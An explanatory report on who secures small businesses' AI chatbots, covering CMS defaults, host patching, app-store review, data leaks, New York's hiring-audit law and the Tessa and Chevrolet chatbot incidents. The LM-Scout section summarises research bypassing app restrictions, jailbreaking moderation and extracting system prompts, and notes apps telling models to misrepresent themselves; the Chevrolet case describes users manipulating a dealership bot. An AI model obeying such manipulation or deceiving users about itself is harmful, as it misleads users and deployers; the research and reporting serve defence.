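
Drupal, another CMS, has a stronger way of setting defaults. Drupal CMS, launched in January 2025, is a distribution, meaning a CMS packaged with chosen plugins and settings that become the defaults for every site built from it. It offers an optional set of AI plugins, which Drupal calls modules. If the makers of Drupal CMS decide that an AI assistant may draft a page but not publish it, every new site that adds the assistant starts with that limit, even if the agency building the site never considers it.

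Drupal CMS applies most of its settings through "recipes", which run once. The settings then belong to the site, so a better default in the next version doesn't change existing sites. If an agency has forty Drupal CMS sites and builds ten more a year, then a year after a default improves, only ten of its fifty sites have it, unless someone changes the other forty by hand.

Security advisories cover the older sites better. Drupal's security team publishes them for Drupal itself and for stable releases of modules whose maintainers have opted in, and a site can email its administrator when it needs an update. Someone normally still has to install the update, so a practice with no technical staff would probably have been better off with WordPress's forced update in July than with an email.

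In Drupal, API keys also often end up as plain text in the database and in the files that developers export to copy a site's settings. Drupal's main AI module relies on a separate Key module, which can fetch a key from a file or an environment variable outside the database. The Key module can also save the key with the site's ordinary settings, so here too the key's safety depends on which option the distribution or the agency selects.

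### Repairs that only a host can make

WordPress runs on PHP, a programming language that the host installs on its servers. On 21 October 2026, the PHP project fixed two critical flaws that let strangers run code on a server. *PHP2Shell* (Dubey, 2026) explains that no update to WordPress or a plugin could repair them. The attack could also read the server's working memory, which can contain API keys, so an agency that had moved its client's key from the database to an environment variable was still at risk.

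How much the owner had to do depended on the host and the type of contract. The table compares responses to wp2shell with responses to the PHP flaws. The wp2shell responses come from WordPress VIP (2026) and Pantheon's *WordPress 7.0.2 Security Release now available* (2026). The PHP responses come from Stewart's *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (2026) and Jadin's *Reclaiming the PHP2Shell* (2026).

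| Host and service | Flaw | What the host did | What the customer had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPress VIP | wp2shell | Updated every affected site | Nothing |
| Pantheon | wp2shell | Made the update available the same day | Apply it |
| WordPress.com | PHP | Protected every site by the day of the release | Nothing |
| Reclaim Hosting, shared | PHP | Installed the repaired version within a day | Nothing |
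| Reclaim Hosting, managed | PHP | Did the same, and moved sites off old versions of PHP | Check any site that had moved |
| Reclaim Hosting, cloud | PHP | Made the repaired version available the next day | Restart on it within five days |

Pantheon and Reclaim's cloud service give customers more control over their sites but also make them responsible for applying repairs. This suits a company with developers, but a dental practice that uses such a service because its agency prefers it may never learn that it is responsible for repairs.

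Old software caused most of the extra work. The PHP project patched only version 8.2 and later, but Reclaim had kept earlier versions running so customers' old sites wouldn't break. Reclaim therefore had to move the sites of about 34 schools in bulk. It now removes each version of PHP when official support ends, which will break some neglected sites but leave fewer to fix in an emergency.

Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reports that several security companies saw exploitation attempts before the patch came out, so even the fastest host was slightly too late for the first ones. The damage seems to have been limited, since SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports confirmed break-ins but no mass attacks.

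A host can use the same control to add software to its customers' sites. *Issue #1* of the newsletter wpstack reports that the host SiteGround installed an AI plugin on a million customers' sites without asking. If so, some small businesses became deployers of AI without deciding to.

### Why host firewalls stop few attacks

Many hosts advertise a firewall that blocks attacks before they reach a site. In 2025 Patchstack tested these defences by attacking sites at several popular hosts. The defences blocked 12% of attacks in the first test, which used WordPress flaws that attackers were already exploiting, and 26% in the second.

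The defences did not necessarily improve between the tests. The second test covered more flaws, including generic ones that also occur outside WordPress, and the hosts' own firewalls were somewhat better at stopping those. Suppose a firewall always stops 12% of WordPress-specific attacks and 60% of generic ones (the 60% is invented). If 29% of the attacks in a test are generic, the same firewall will block 26% overall. For a chatbot plugin on WordPress, 12% is probably the better estimate of the share of attacks a host's firewall would stop.

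Patchstack has an interest in low scores. It sells hosts protection that applies a specific rule to each site with a vulnerable plugin, and it offers them a free test of their defences. It also chose which flaws to test. But hosts with similar products got very different results. Patchstack attributes this to how each host had set up its firewall, so a host may be able to improve without buying anything.

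Low scores are also to be expected because a firewall looks for requests that resemble an attack, and a request that exploits a missing permission check looks like normal traffic from a logged-in user. Two of the three AI Engine flaws worked this way. To block those requests, a general firewall would have needed a rule that this particular plugin should refuse a subscriber's commands. Instructions planted in a customer's review are even harder to detect, because they look like ordinary text about a water bottle.

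## Do app stores catch unsafe wrapper apps?

Apple or Google usually reviews a phone app before the public can download it, whereas anyone can add a chatbot to a website without permission. Either company can refuse an unsafe wrapper app or remove it later. But many serious faults are on the developer's servers, which reviewers mostly don't inspect.

### Limits that exist only on the phone

Developers of wrapper apps usually pay the model provider according to how much text their users send and receive, so most limit what users can do. In *LM-Scout*, Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues (2025) examined 181 Android apps by hand and got past at least one restriction in 127 of them (70%). They sorted the restrictions into four types.

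| Restriction | What it is for | Apps that had it | Apps where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | Limits the number or length of messages and replies | 139 | 105 (76%) |
| Topic | Keeps the chatbot to the app's subject | 46 | 28 (61%) |
| Moderation | Blocks harmful answers | 120 | 98 (82%) |
| Private data | Keeps the system prompt and other confidential information secret | 79 | 54 (68%) |

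Many of the failures occurred because the app enforced a restriction only on the user's device. A skilled user can change what an app does or sends from a device they control, so a restriction is reliable only if the developer's server checks it too. Of the 68 apps that limited the length of a message, 63 enforced the limit only on the phone, and the researchers got past all 63. The other five checked the length on the server, and the limit held in all of them. The chatbot plugins that relied on a conversation stored in the visitor's browser had much the same flaw.

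Moving a restriction to the server helps less when the restriction is an instruction to the model. The researchers recovered the instructions from 22 of the 24 apps that kept them on the phone and from 34 of the 58 that added them on the server. A user can't delete an instruction that the server adds, but may still get the model to reveal it.

The moderation figure is the most dated. It mainly measures the models' own refusals, which the researchers tested with two harmful questions and already-public jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards). At least one of the apps ran on GPT-3.5, and today's models would probably refuse more often. A better model wouldn't fix a missing quota check, though, because that check has to run on the developer's server.

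The researchers also built a program that opens an app, finds its chatbot and tries to use the model without the app's limits. They ran it on 2,950 recently updated apps whose descriptions suggested they used a language model, and it gained unrestricted use of the model in 120, or 4%. This is much lower than 70% partly because getting past a single limit did not count. The program also often failed to find the chat window. When a person did that step for 40 apps, the program succeeded with 18 more. It relied on GPT-3 and GPT-4, so a current agent would probably get further.

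Some of the faults came from companies further up the chain. In 65 cases, the program found a working API key or similar credential in the app's code, where anyone who downloads the app can look for it. Twenty-two of these were keyboard apps built with the same toolkit, Tappa, whose sample code puts the key in the app. Safer sample code could have prevented all 22 faults. Two other apps used Anthropic's Java toolkit, whose instructions told developers to write the key into the code, which can be acceptable on a server but not on a phone.

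Ibrahim and colleagues warned the developers they could reach, and 16 apps later became more secure. Many developers didn't reply or considered the problem insignificant. One overlooked the warning for months and answered only after an attack cost the app money.

### 300 million messages in an open database

About 75% of the attacks in *LM-Scout* could have cost the developer money directly. Faults in how an app stores conversations expose its users instead.

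Chat & Ask AI, a wrapper app from the Turkish company Codeway, lets users choose between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In January 2026, a security researcher called Harry found that strangers could read its database. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, Harry had access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. The database held complete chat histories, including messages from people thinking about suicide.

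Codeway kept the chats in Firebase, a Google service that gives app developers a database and other server functions. The Firebase settings let in any "authenticated" user, and anyone could become one. *Millions of peoples' privacy rights reportedly compromised in AI apps data breach* (Maiberg, 2026) reports that Harry told Codeway on 20 January and that the company fixed the fault in all its apps within hours. Codeway's website advertised "enterprise-grade security", and the company claimed to have more than 300 employees, so a lack of staff can't explain the fault.

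The model providers' safeguards had no bearing on this fault. Training and filters affect what a model writes, but the exposed messages were copies that Codeway had stored. Even if a model had refused a dangerous request, the database would have contained both the request and the refusal. OpenAI's usual 30-day limit on its own abuse logs doesn't apply to an integrator's copy. A user who switched from OpenAI's model to Anthropic's, perhaps for privacy, would still have had every message in the same open database.

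Firehound, a registry of apps with exposed data that Harry helped to set up, listed 406 million files and records from over 18 million users. AppleInsider quotes a post in which the researcher gives a count of 380 million messages, also from 18 million users. The record and message counts are compatible because a database contains records other than messages. Codeway's claim of more than 50 million users refers to the app's popularity, not the leak.

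The 300 million messages and 25 million users that 404 Media reported are harder to reconcile with the registry, which lists more messages but fewer users. The counts may date from different days or cover different parts of Codeway's data. Harry also analysed a sample of a million messages from 60,000 users, or about 17 each. That falls between the 12 messages per user implied by 404 Media's totals and the 21 implied by the registry's, so the sample doesn't show which totals are right. It seems safest to say that the database exposed at least 300 million messages from at least 18 million people. All these counts come from the same researcher.

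### Did 196 of 198 apps leak?

When journalists wrote about the Firehound registry, it listed 198 iPhone apps, and data was accessible in 196 of them. OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reported that 196 out of 198 "mostly AI-powered" apps had leaked sensitive data. These figures cover only the apps in the registry, but a reader could easily conclude from them that 99% of AI apps on the App Store are unsafe.

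Firehound lists apps that have a problem, so the share of its listed apps that expose data doesn't show how common the fault is among all apps. 9to5Mac's *Firehound is a huge repository of App Store apps exposing data* describes the project as indexing apps that expose user data. If a scanner checked 2,000 apps, found 196 with open databases, and published those along with two doubtful cases, 99% of the published apps would be faulty, but fewer than 10% of the scanned ones would be.

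heise online's *Millionfold data leaks at AI apps* noted that the criteria for choosing apps were unclear. The page for the project's software, *Firehound Firebase Security Scanner*, gives part of the answer. Whoever runs the scanner supplies a search term for the App Store, the name of an app or a list of apps, and nothing on the page suggests random sampling. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) adds that Harry removes an app once its developer confirms a repair. The proportion of faulty apps on the list would therefore stay near 100% even if most developers fixed theirs.

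Malwarebytes also reports a more useful figure from Harry, who scanned 200 iPhone apps and found the Firebase fault in 103. The 200 include apps that passed, so this is a failure rate. But if Harry chose them by searching for something like "AI chat", the rate applies to the results of that search and not to the whole store. Firehound shows that Apple approved at least 196 apps whose data strangers could reach. It is unknown whether anyone other than researchers took the data.

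A much larger scan found a much lower rate. In *1.4 Billion user records exposed by insecure Firebase instances in top Android*, MrBruh describes downloading the 1.5 million most popular Android apps and finding Firebase settings in about 800,000. Strangers could read user records in 11,126 of them, or 1.4%. Many of the 800,000 use Firebase only to collect usage statistics, so they have no user records there to expose. If one in ten kept user records in Firebase (an invented share), the rate among those would be about 14%. The scan also missed any data not stored under the name "users". Because it covered apps of every kind, it indicates how common the fault is in general, but not in wrapper apps specifically.

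### Google runs the database and the store

MrBruh sent Google the list of exposed databases. Google's support team replied that it could not use outside lists to notify owners, and that its automatic alerts already covered unsafe settings. A second Google team closed the report as "Intended Behavior", arguing that Google can't know whether a customer wants a database to be public and that intervening could break apps that work as intended. The team also said that databases are private by default and that Google emails owners weekly about risky settings.

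MrBruh found that Firebase's control panel warned developers who opened a database to everyone, but not those who opened it to any logged-in user, which was roughly the setting at Codeway. Google said it was considering a warning for that setting too. MrBruh emailed the developers directly, and 8,270 of the emails were delivered. A month later, 228 databases were secure, which is less than 3% of the number of emails delivered.

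Dan Guido, who runs the security company Trail of Bits, thinks Google is best placed to fix this. In 404 Media's *App for Quitting Porn Leaked Users' Masturbation Habits*, Guido suggests that Google could detect open databases and warn the owner prominently, block the settings, or require the owner to explicitly accept them. The last option seems to answer Google's objection, because an owner who wants public data can confirm it. Guido says Amazon has already solved a similar problem with its storage service.

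Google could also run the check when a developer submits an app to Google Play. The settings are in the file the developer uploads, and MrBruh and a few friends extracted them from 1.5 million apps in a week. Testing the 800,000 databases took about five hours of running time. Apple doesn't run Firebase, but it could require developers in the App Store to permit such a test.

A store can also act when a developer won't. The app in 404 Media's second story exposed intimate details about more than 600,000 people, including about 100,000 who had identified themselves as minors. A researcher warned its creator in September, and the creator promised a quick fix. When a journalist called later, the creator denied that the app had exposed anything. The journalist then opened a new account, and the researcher could see it appear in the database. Apple or Google could have suspended the app until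 the developer closed the database. Neither company answered 404 Media's request for comment.

### What the stores' rules cover

Both stores have rules that apply to wrapper apps. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require developers to disclose where they will share personal data with third parties, "including with third-party AI", and to get explicit permission first. Apple added the AI wording in November 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Apple tightens App review rules on AI data sharing* (2025). If the dental practice offered an iPhone app, the app should therefore tell patients, before they send a message, that OpenAI will receive it, though patients using the practice's website might never find out.

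Apple enforces this rule at least sometimes. In *My App Review Rejection*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a first-time developer quotes Apple rejecting an app because it "appears to share" personal data with an AI service without explaining what it sends and to whom. Apple would not accept an explanation given only in the terms of service or privacy policy. But if the app did not use outside AI, the developer only had to say so in a reply and in the review information, so a dishonest developer could presumably make the same claim falsely.

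Apple may have to rely on such statements. A well-built wrapper app sends messages to the developer's server, which forwards them to the model provider. This keeps the API key off the phone, as Ibrahim and colleagues recommend, but a reviewer who monitors the phone's traffic then sees only its connection to the developer's server. Asking the chatbot which model it uses isn't reliable either, since Ibrahim and colleagues found two apps that instructed the model to pass itself off as a more advanced version.

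The rule on third-party AI also would not have prevented the leak at Codeway, because users could have agreed to share their messages with OpenAI without knowing that Codeway's own database was open. A separate Apple guideline does cover the leak, since it requires "appropriate security measures" for user information. However, heise online reports that Apple's reviewers apparently check for malware and breaches of its development rules but do not check developers' servers.

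Google Play's main rule is about what the AI produces. Google's *AI-Generated Content* makes developers responsible for preventing prohibited material, such as content that exploits children. Apps must also let users report offensive output without leaving the app, a requirement Google introduced in 2023 (9to5Google, *Google Play requiring gen AI apps to let you easily report offensive*, 2023).

These reports go to the developer. The policy doesn't require the developer to pass them on to Google or the model provider, so if the developer ignores them, others may never learn of the problem. Google also exempts some limited uses of AI, such as productivity apps that use it to improve an existing feature. The policy clearly applies to Chat & Ask AI, but a dental practice's booking app with a small chat helper might fall outside it. In July 2026, Google told developers that its rules on user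 data, including disclosure and consent, also apply when an app uses another company's AI.

### What review can miss

Apple's review usually takes 24 to 48 hours and combines automated and human checks. Developers have to supply a working account and keep their servers running during the review, so a reviewer can talk to the chatbot. But a few conversations can easily miss a rare problem. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 200, and a reviewer has ten conversations with it. The chance of seeing the problem is about 5% (1 − 0.995¹⁰). If users then have a million conversations, about 5,000 will include dangerous advice.

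The developer can also replace the system prompt, the model or the filter on the server after approval, without submitting a new version of the app. Apple's rules forbid hidden features and require developers to describe changes, but Apple can enforce those rules only when it notices a violation.

| Fault | Where it is | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| API key inside the app | The app's code | An automated scan of the submitted file |
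| Quota enforced only on the phone | The developer's server | A test of whether the server applies the limit |
| Open database | The developer's cloud account | A test that counts the records a stranger could read |
| Unsafe answers | The model and its instructions | Many test conversations, repeated after approval |
| Hidden functions | A server that chooses what each user sees | Visits by testers who look like ordinary users |

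Some developers deliberately hide functions. In November 2026, WIRED and the non-profit AI Forensics exposed a network of more than 400 apps and web domains that posed as everyday tools but contained "nudify" functions, which turn photographs of real people into sexual images. According to Bot Mutiny's *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains Posing as Pet Photo and Workout* (2026), an installed app sent a server data on where the user had come from, and the server's response determined whether the app showed its innocent or explicit version. Arriving through a Facebook or Instagram advertisement appeared to be one trigger for the explicit version. A reviewer who opened the app directly would probably have seen the innocent version, such as a pet-portrait tool.

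Gangwar (2026) reports in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* that the investigators traced the network to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong. The reports don't establish whose AI models the apps used, so some may not be wrapper apps. However, a wrapper app could deceive a reviewer in the same way.

### Nudify apps in plain view

Other nudify apps were much easier to find, although both stores ban them. The Tech Transparency Project (TTP), a watchdog group, searched the stores several times in 2026.

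For January, the table uses Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) and Apple World Today's *Apple and Google's app stores continue to host dozens of 'nudify' apps* (2026). For April, it uses Android Authority (2026) and IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. For July, it uses Tate's *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action against* (2026) and Pal's *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (2026). The last two rows use Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) and AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026).

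| 2026 | Who raised the problem | Apps identified | Reported response |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | TTP | 47 on the App Store, 55 on Google Play | Apple said it removed 28 |
| April | TTP | 18 on the App Store, 20 on Google Play | Apple removed 15, Google seven |
| July | San Francisco's city attorney | 13 across both stores | Apple removed several |
| October | TTP | 135 across both stores | The stores removed some |
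| November | WIRED and AI Forensics | More than 400 apps and domains | Apple removed 19 |

In each of these cases, the stores acted after outsiders had found the apps. Reports of the response differ. Engadget says Apple removed 24 apps in January and Google suspended several. The table can't show whether the problem grew, because the searches used different methods and may have found some of the same apps.

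Concealment can't explain all of this. In April, typing a few letters into the App Store's search box could bring up a suggestion that led to such apps, and 31 of the apps TTP found were rated suitable for minors. Both stores could have found them by running the same searches. The stores also take a share of what these apps earn, which gives them some reason not to look hard.

For its October study, TTP set up four accounts for a fictional 13-year-old, two of them with parental controls. Bot Mutiny's *Researchers' 13-Year-Old Test Accounts Downloaded 135 'Nudify' Apps From Apple and Google* (2026) reports that the restricted Apple account could still download 24 of the nudify apps and the restricted Google account 51. The controls relied on age ratings, which both stores largely leave to developers, so parents who used them were trusting developers to describe their own apps accurately.

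The 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads in total, an average of about 41 million each, so the list probably includes popular image and video tools that most people use for other purposes. A store could require a working filter in these apps instead of removing them, but it would have to keep testing the filters, because developers can weaken them on the server at any time.

Removing an app from a store also leaves it on the phones of people who have already installed it. TTP found that nudify apps still worked on its test phones after the stores had taken them down. Ibrahim and colleagues found that two apps had disappeared from Google Play but the servers behind their chatbots still responded. A store can stop new downloads, but ending the service for existing users may require the developer to shut down the server or, for a wrapper app, the model provider to close the developer's account.

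## What do small deployers and their agencies do with the duties they are given?

Lawmakers often give safety duties to the deployer, the organisation that deals with the public, even when it bought the AI from someone else. The deployer is easy to find and decides whether to use the system. New York City took this approach with hiring software, and researchers have since measured what employers did.

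### New York's audits of hiring software

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that scores, ranks or classifies job applicants. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The vendors that make these tools have no duties under the law, although most employers lease their tools from them. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) notes that a vendor can refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets.

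The audits compare how often applicants of each sex and racial group advance. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for the audits of 391 employers in autumn 2023, as job applicants would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found that 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

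These figures don't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. The law applies only if the software's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other criterion or overrules another conclusion, such as a recruiter's. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet this test, so two employers can use the same tool and have different duties. An employer with no visible audit may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law or may think it is exempt. It may still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it decided not to publish. It may also have emailed its notices to candidates, or put the documents where the students didn't find them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. The researchers also wrote to employers, and 23 of the 26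 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

Some employers probably choose not to post their audits. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. The fine for not posting can reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a bad audit would help the plaintiff. An employer with a poor result may therefore prefer to risk the fine.

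The published audits are also incomplete. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for them and had found 116 by November 2024, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Many lacked data on some applicants' sex or race, which can change the result. If another 50 applicants in the example above hadn't stated their sex and ten of them had advanced, the published ratio for women would still be 0.8, but the true ratio would be 0.67 if all 50 were women and 1 if all were men.

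Most of the employers that Wright and colleagues sampled had hired Cornell graduates, and others were among the country's top providers of internships. Many of them presumably have lawyers and a personnel department. A four-chair dental practice that leased a tool to sort receptionist applications would have neither, and would most likely rely on the vendor's audit. Some of the larger employers also relied on a vendor's audit. Several employers had published the same report, so the 18 posted audits included only 13 different ones.

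### Few complaints and one violation

New York's enforcement was weak as well. The State Comptroller examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

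The department's commissioner had told the city council in June 2025 that the department had received few complaints. That is poor evidence that employers were complying if callers usually ended up at the wrong office. Applicants also rarely know that software has rejected them. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, added that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job when the law passed. The department has since accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

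Enforcement was weak, so employers that could have complied had little reason to, and the 5% in the New York evidence can't show whether employers were unable or unwilling to comply. Unwillingness seems more likely for a company with a legal department. Inability probably matters more for a small business that can't see inside the tool, and higher fines alone wouldn't make it able to comply.

The law did change some behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the rules. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. An employer of any size can make that decision without the vendor's help.

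### How people who run websites choose outside services

Website owners have long been responsible for other companies' code on their sites, such as visitor statistics, maps and payment forms. Since 2018, EU data protection law has required them to protect visitors' privacy by default. *Privacy Rarely Considered* (Utz, Holz and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 395 people who build or run websites about how they choose and set up these services. The researchers presented the survey as one about web technology and raised privacy only towards the end, so that participants wouldn't give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

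Participants mostly chose a service because it was easy to add, had the right features, was cheap or was already familiar. Privacy was rarely the deciding factor, and few participants reported changing a service's default settings. Participants generally understood that a payment service collects financial data, but were less aware that any embedded service can receive a visitor's IP address.

The survey predates today's chatbots, and it recruited participants through GitHub, so they probably had more technical skill than a typical small-business owner. Even they seldom changed the defaults, so it isn't surprising that most small deployers' chatbots still run on template prompts.

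Those who changed the defaults often did so after a court ruling or guidance from a data protection authority. A regulator that wants small deployers to act may therefore be more effective if it names a particular setting, which the plugin must already offer, than if it announces a general duty to be careful.

### What small firms know about AI rules

In June 2025, the Dutch Chamber of Commerce (KVK) surveyed 651 entrepreneurs, including self-employed people. KVK's *SMEs are aware of the possible impact, but do not act* reports that half didn't know about the EU AI Act, 7% were well informed and 2–3% were actively preparing for it. About three in ten used tools such as ChatGPT. Even if everyone preparing for the Act used these tools, only about one in ten users was preparing (3% ÷ 30%).

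Doing nothing may be reasonable for many of these firms. KVK itself tells small businesses that the risk from generative AI is usually limited and that their obligations are minor. The four in ten that didn't know whether the Act would affect them are more worrying, because a firm has to know that before it can sensibly decide to do nothing. Awareness may have improved since then.

Size matters even among small businesses. In the Dutch survey, 44% of firms with at least ten employees expected the Act to affect them, compared with 22% of smaller ones. Medium-sized firms also scored consistently higher than the smallest ones in a survey about the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products, according to the EU website EU Transition Pathways. Over 70% of respondents to that survey wanted practical help such as technical guidance and document templates. They named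 limited money, staff and time as the main obstacles.

Staff training is also patchy. Bitkom (2026), a German industry association, found that 43% of companies offered no training in AI. The survey was not limited to small firms, which may well train less. Meanwhile, adoption is growing. Zimmermann (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz im Mittelstand*, finds that 20% of small and medium-sized German firms use AI and that they mostly choose tools that are easy to use. Dialogic's *AI Use in SMEs* (2025), a study for the Dutch economics ministry, found that small businesses lacked the knowledge and capacity even to choose useful applications, so they are unlikely to be able to audit them.

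### The agency after the handover

A small deployer may expect its web agency to fill this gap, but there is little evidence on what agencies do with AI. KMU Forschung Austria (2026) surveyed firms in Austria's information and consulting sector, which is much broader than web agencies. Of the firms that used AI or planned to, 16% said one purpose was to offer it to clients. That figure does not show who tests the systems or what agencies promise in their contracts, so the agency's position has to be inferred from how the work is organised.

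An agency usually earns most of its fee by delivering a working site. It chooses the plugin, writes or copies the system prompt, connects the booking calendar and shows the client how to log in. If the client also pays for maintenance, the agency will probably look at the site again. If not, its involvement may end the day the chatbot goes live, even though the chatbot can change whenever the plugin maker or model provider updates something.

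The agency may still hold the account that receives technical warnings after it stops working for the practice. If a model is about to be retired or a key has leaked, the notice then goes to the agency, and the practice doesn't know about it.

Agencies also save time by reusing one set-up for many clients. Suppose an agency has given forty clinics the same prompt and then notices that it lacks the line about heavy bleeding. At 15 minutes a site, correcting all forty takes ten hours. If only 25 of the clinics pay for maintenance, nearly four of those hours are unpaid. Some of the other 15 may have changed their passwords, and contacting them means admitting a mistake. The agency therefore has good reasons to fix the 25 and leave the rest uncorrected.

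Reusing a prompt can also help. An agency can give forty clinics a careful prompt that none of them could have written, and a bad answer at one clinic can alert the agency to a fault at all the others. Austin Ginder's search for the Essential Plugin backdoor also began with one client's report, but he was still maintaining his other clients' sites.

A maintenance contract for an ordinary website may cover updates and backups without mentioning the chatbot's answers. For a chatbot, the contract would need to specify who owns the model account, who reads the logs, who receives warnings and who may switch the bot off. It should also require the supplier to announce any change in how the bot produces its answers. An unannounced change of this kind caused problems for a US charity in 2023.

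### Diet advice from an eating-disorder charity

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) ran a helpline for more than 20 years. Nearly 70,000 people used it in its last full year, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. In March 2023, NEDA told the volunteers it would close the helpline and make more use of Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders.

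Researchers funded by NEDA designed Tessa to be rule-based, so it could give only answers written in advance. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team, said they had thought AI wasn't ready for these users. But in 2022 Cass, the company that operated the chatbot, added a feature that used generative AI to compose new answers. In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the upgrade. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Cass never told the charity about it and that NEDA would not have approved.

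There had been warnings. In October 2022, the head of another eating-disorder charity sent screenshots in which Tessa divided snacks into healthy and unhealthy. That language was quickly removed, but Cass and the designers disagree about who wrote it. Rauws said NEDA reported another bad answer early in 2023, this time from the generative feature. Thompson said she didn't know which incident he meant.

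In late May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder herself, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. Tessa recommended losing one to two pounds a week and eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Maxwell posted about this on social media and sent screenshots to NEDA, which took Tessa down within 24 hours. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) notes that news of the plan to replace the helpline's staff had come out less than a week earlier.

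NEDA could quickly switch off its chatbot, Tessa, but it had already decided to close its helpline. It still offered a screening tool and a directory of resources, but neither can hold a conversation. If the helpline had stayed open, NEDA could have sent Tessa's users there while somebody investigated.

### A Chevrolet for one dollar

In December 2023, a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, had a website chatbot labeled "powered by ChatGPT". It was supplied by Fullpath, which sells software to car dealers. Chris White, a software engineer looking at cars, asked the chatbot to write a computer program, and it did. After his screenshots spread, other people experimented with it, and one got it to agree to sell a car for a dollar.

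Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) describes how Fullpath found out about the prank. Its chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, received an automatic alert that a client's website had unusually high traffic, and moments later an employee shared a post about what had happened. Fullpath shut down the bot on that site. When a reporter called the dealership, a salesperson knew only that there had been some strange activity, and the marketing team was in meetings all day.

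Fullpath also released an update that detects and bans such users, according to The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership's AI Chatbot*. Several hundred dealers used the product, so Fullpath's work could protect all of them. Fullpath told The Autopian that the bot had "thwarted every attempt" to hack it. This is hard to reconcile with the screenshots, unless Fullpath counted only attempts to access the dealership's data. Business Insider did see logs in which the bot often refused silly requests.

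The table sets out what each link in the two chains knew and did.

| Link | What it knew beforehand | What it could have done | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa's designers | That AI was risky for these users | Little, because Cass ran the bot | Designed a rule-based bot |
| Cass | That Tessa now composed new answers | Get NEDA's approval, or leave the feature off | Corrected individual answers |
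| NEDA | That Tessa had given at least one bad answer | Retest Tessa before relying on it more | Took Tessa offline |
| OpenAI | No sign that it knew of this bot | Train the model to put the deployer's instructions first | No known action |
| Fullpath | How its bot worked at several hundred dealers | Test it with hostile users before launch | Shut off one bot and released an update |
| Dealership | Little, judging by the salesperson | Try off-topic questions, or do without a bot | No known action |

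In each case, the integrator had the most control over the bot, but a member of the public discovered the problem. A surge in traffic set off Fullpath's alert, which would not have gone off if the bot had misinformed a single customer about a car's brakes. Well-known incidents are also the ones that somebody posted online, so they probably make detection look faster than it usually is.

### Only the deployer knows the setting

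Tessa is also a good argument for leaving some duties with deployers. Advice to lose a pound or two a week would be unremarkable on a gym's website. Maxwell said it might sound harmless to most people, but it is dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. A model provider can't ban such advice everywhere and may not know which website a question comes from, whereas NEDA knew who its users were.

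Sharma and Molamohammadi describe the same problem in hiring. Vendors often can't see how their tools perform at each employer, and a system trained on one company's data may be biased at another with different applicants. Employers also choose settings, such as cut-off scores, that affect which applicants advance. If the law made vendors solely responsible, employers would have less reason to consider how their settings and applicants affect the results.

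Sharma and Molamohammadi propose more disclosure by vendors and audits of the complete system, rather than leaving deployers to carry the burden alone. They think no single company could see enough to audit the whole system, even if everyone cooperated. Their argument rests on published research and legal texts, and they did not test any hiring systems themselves.

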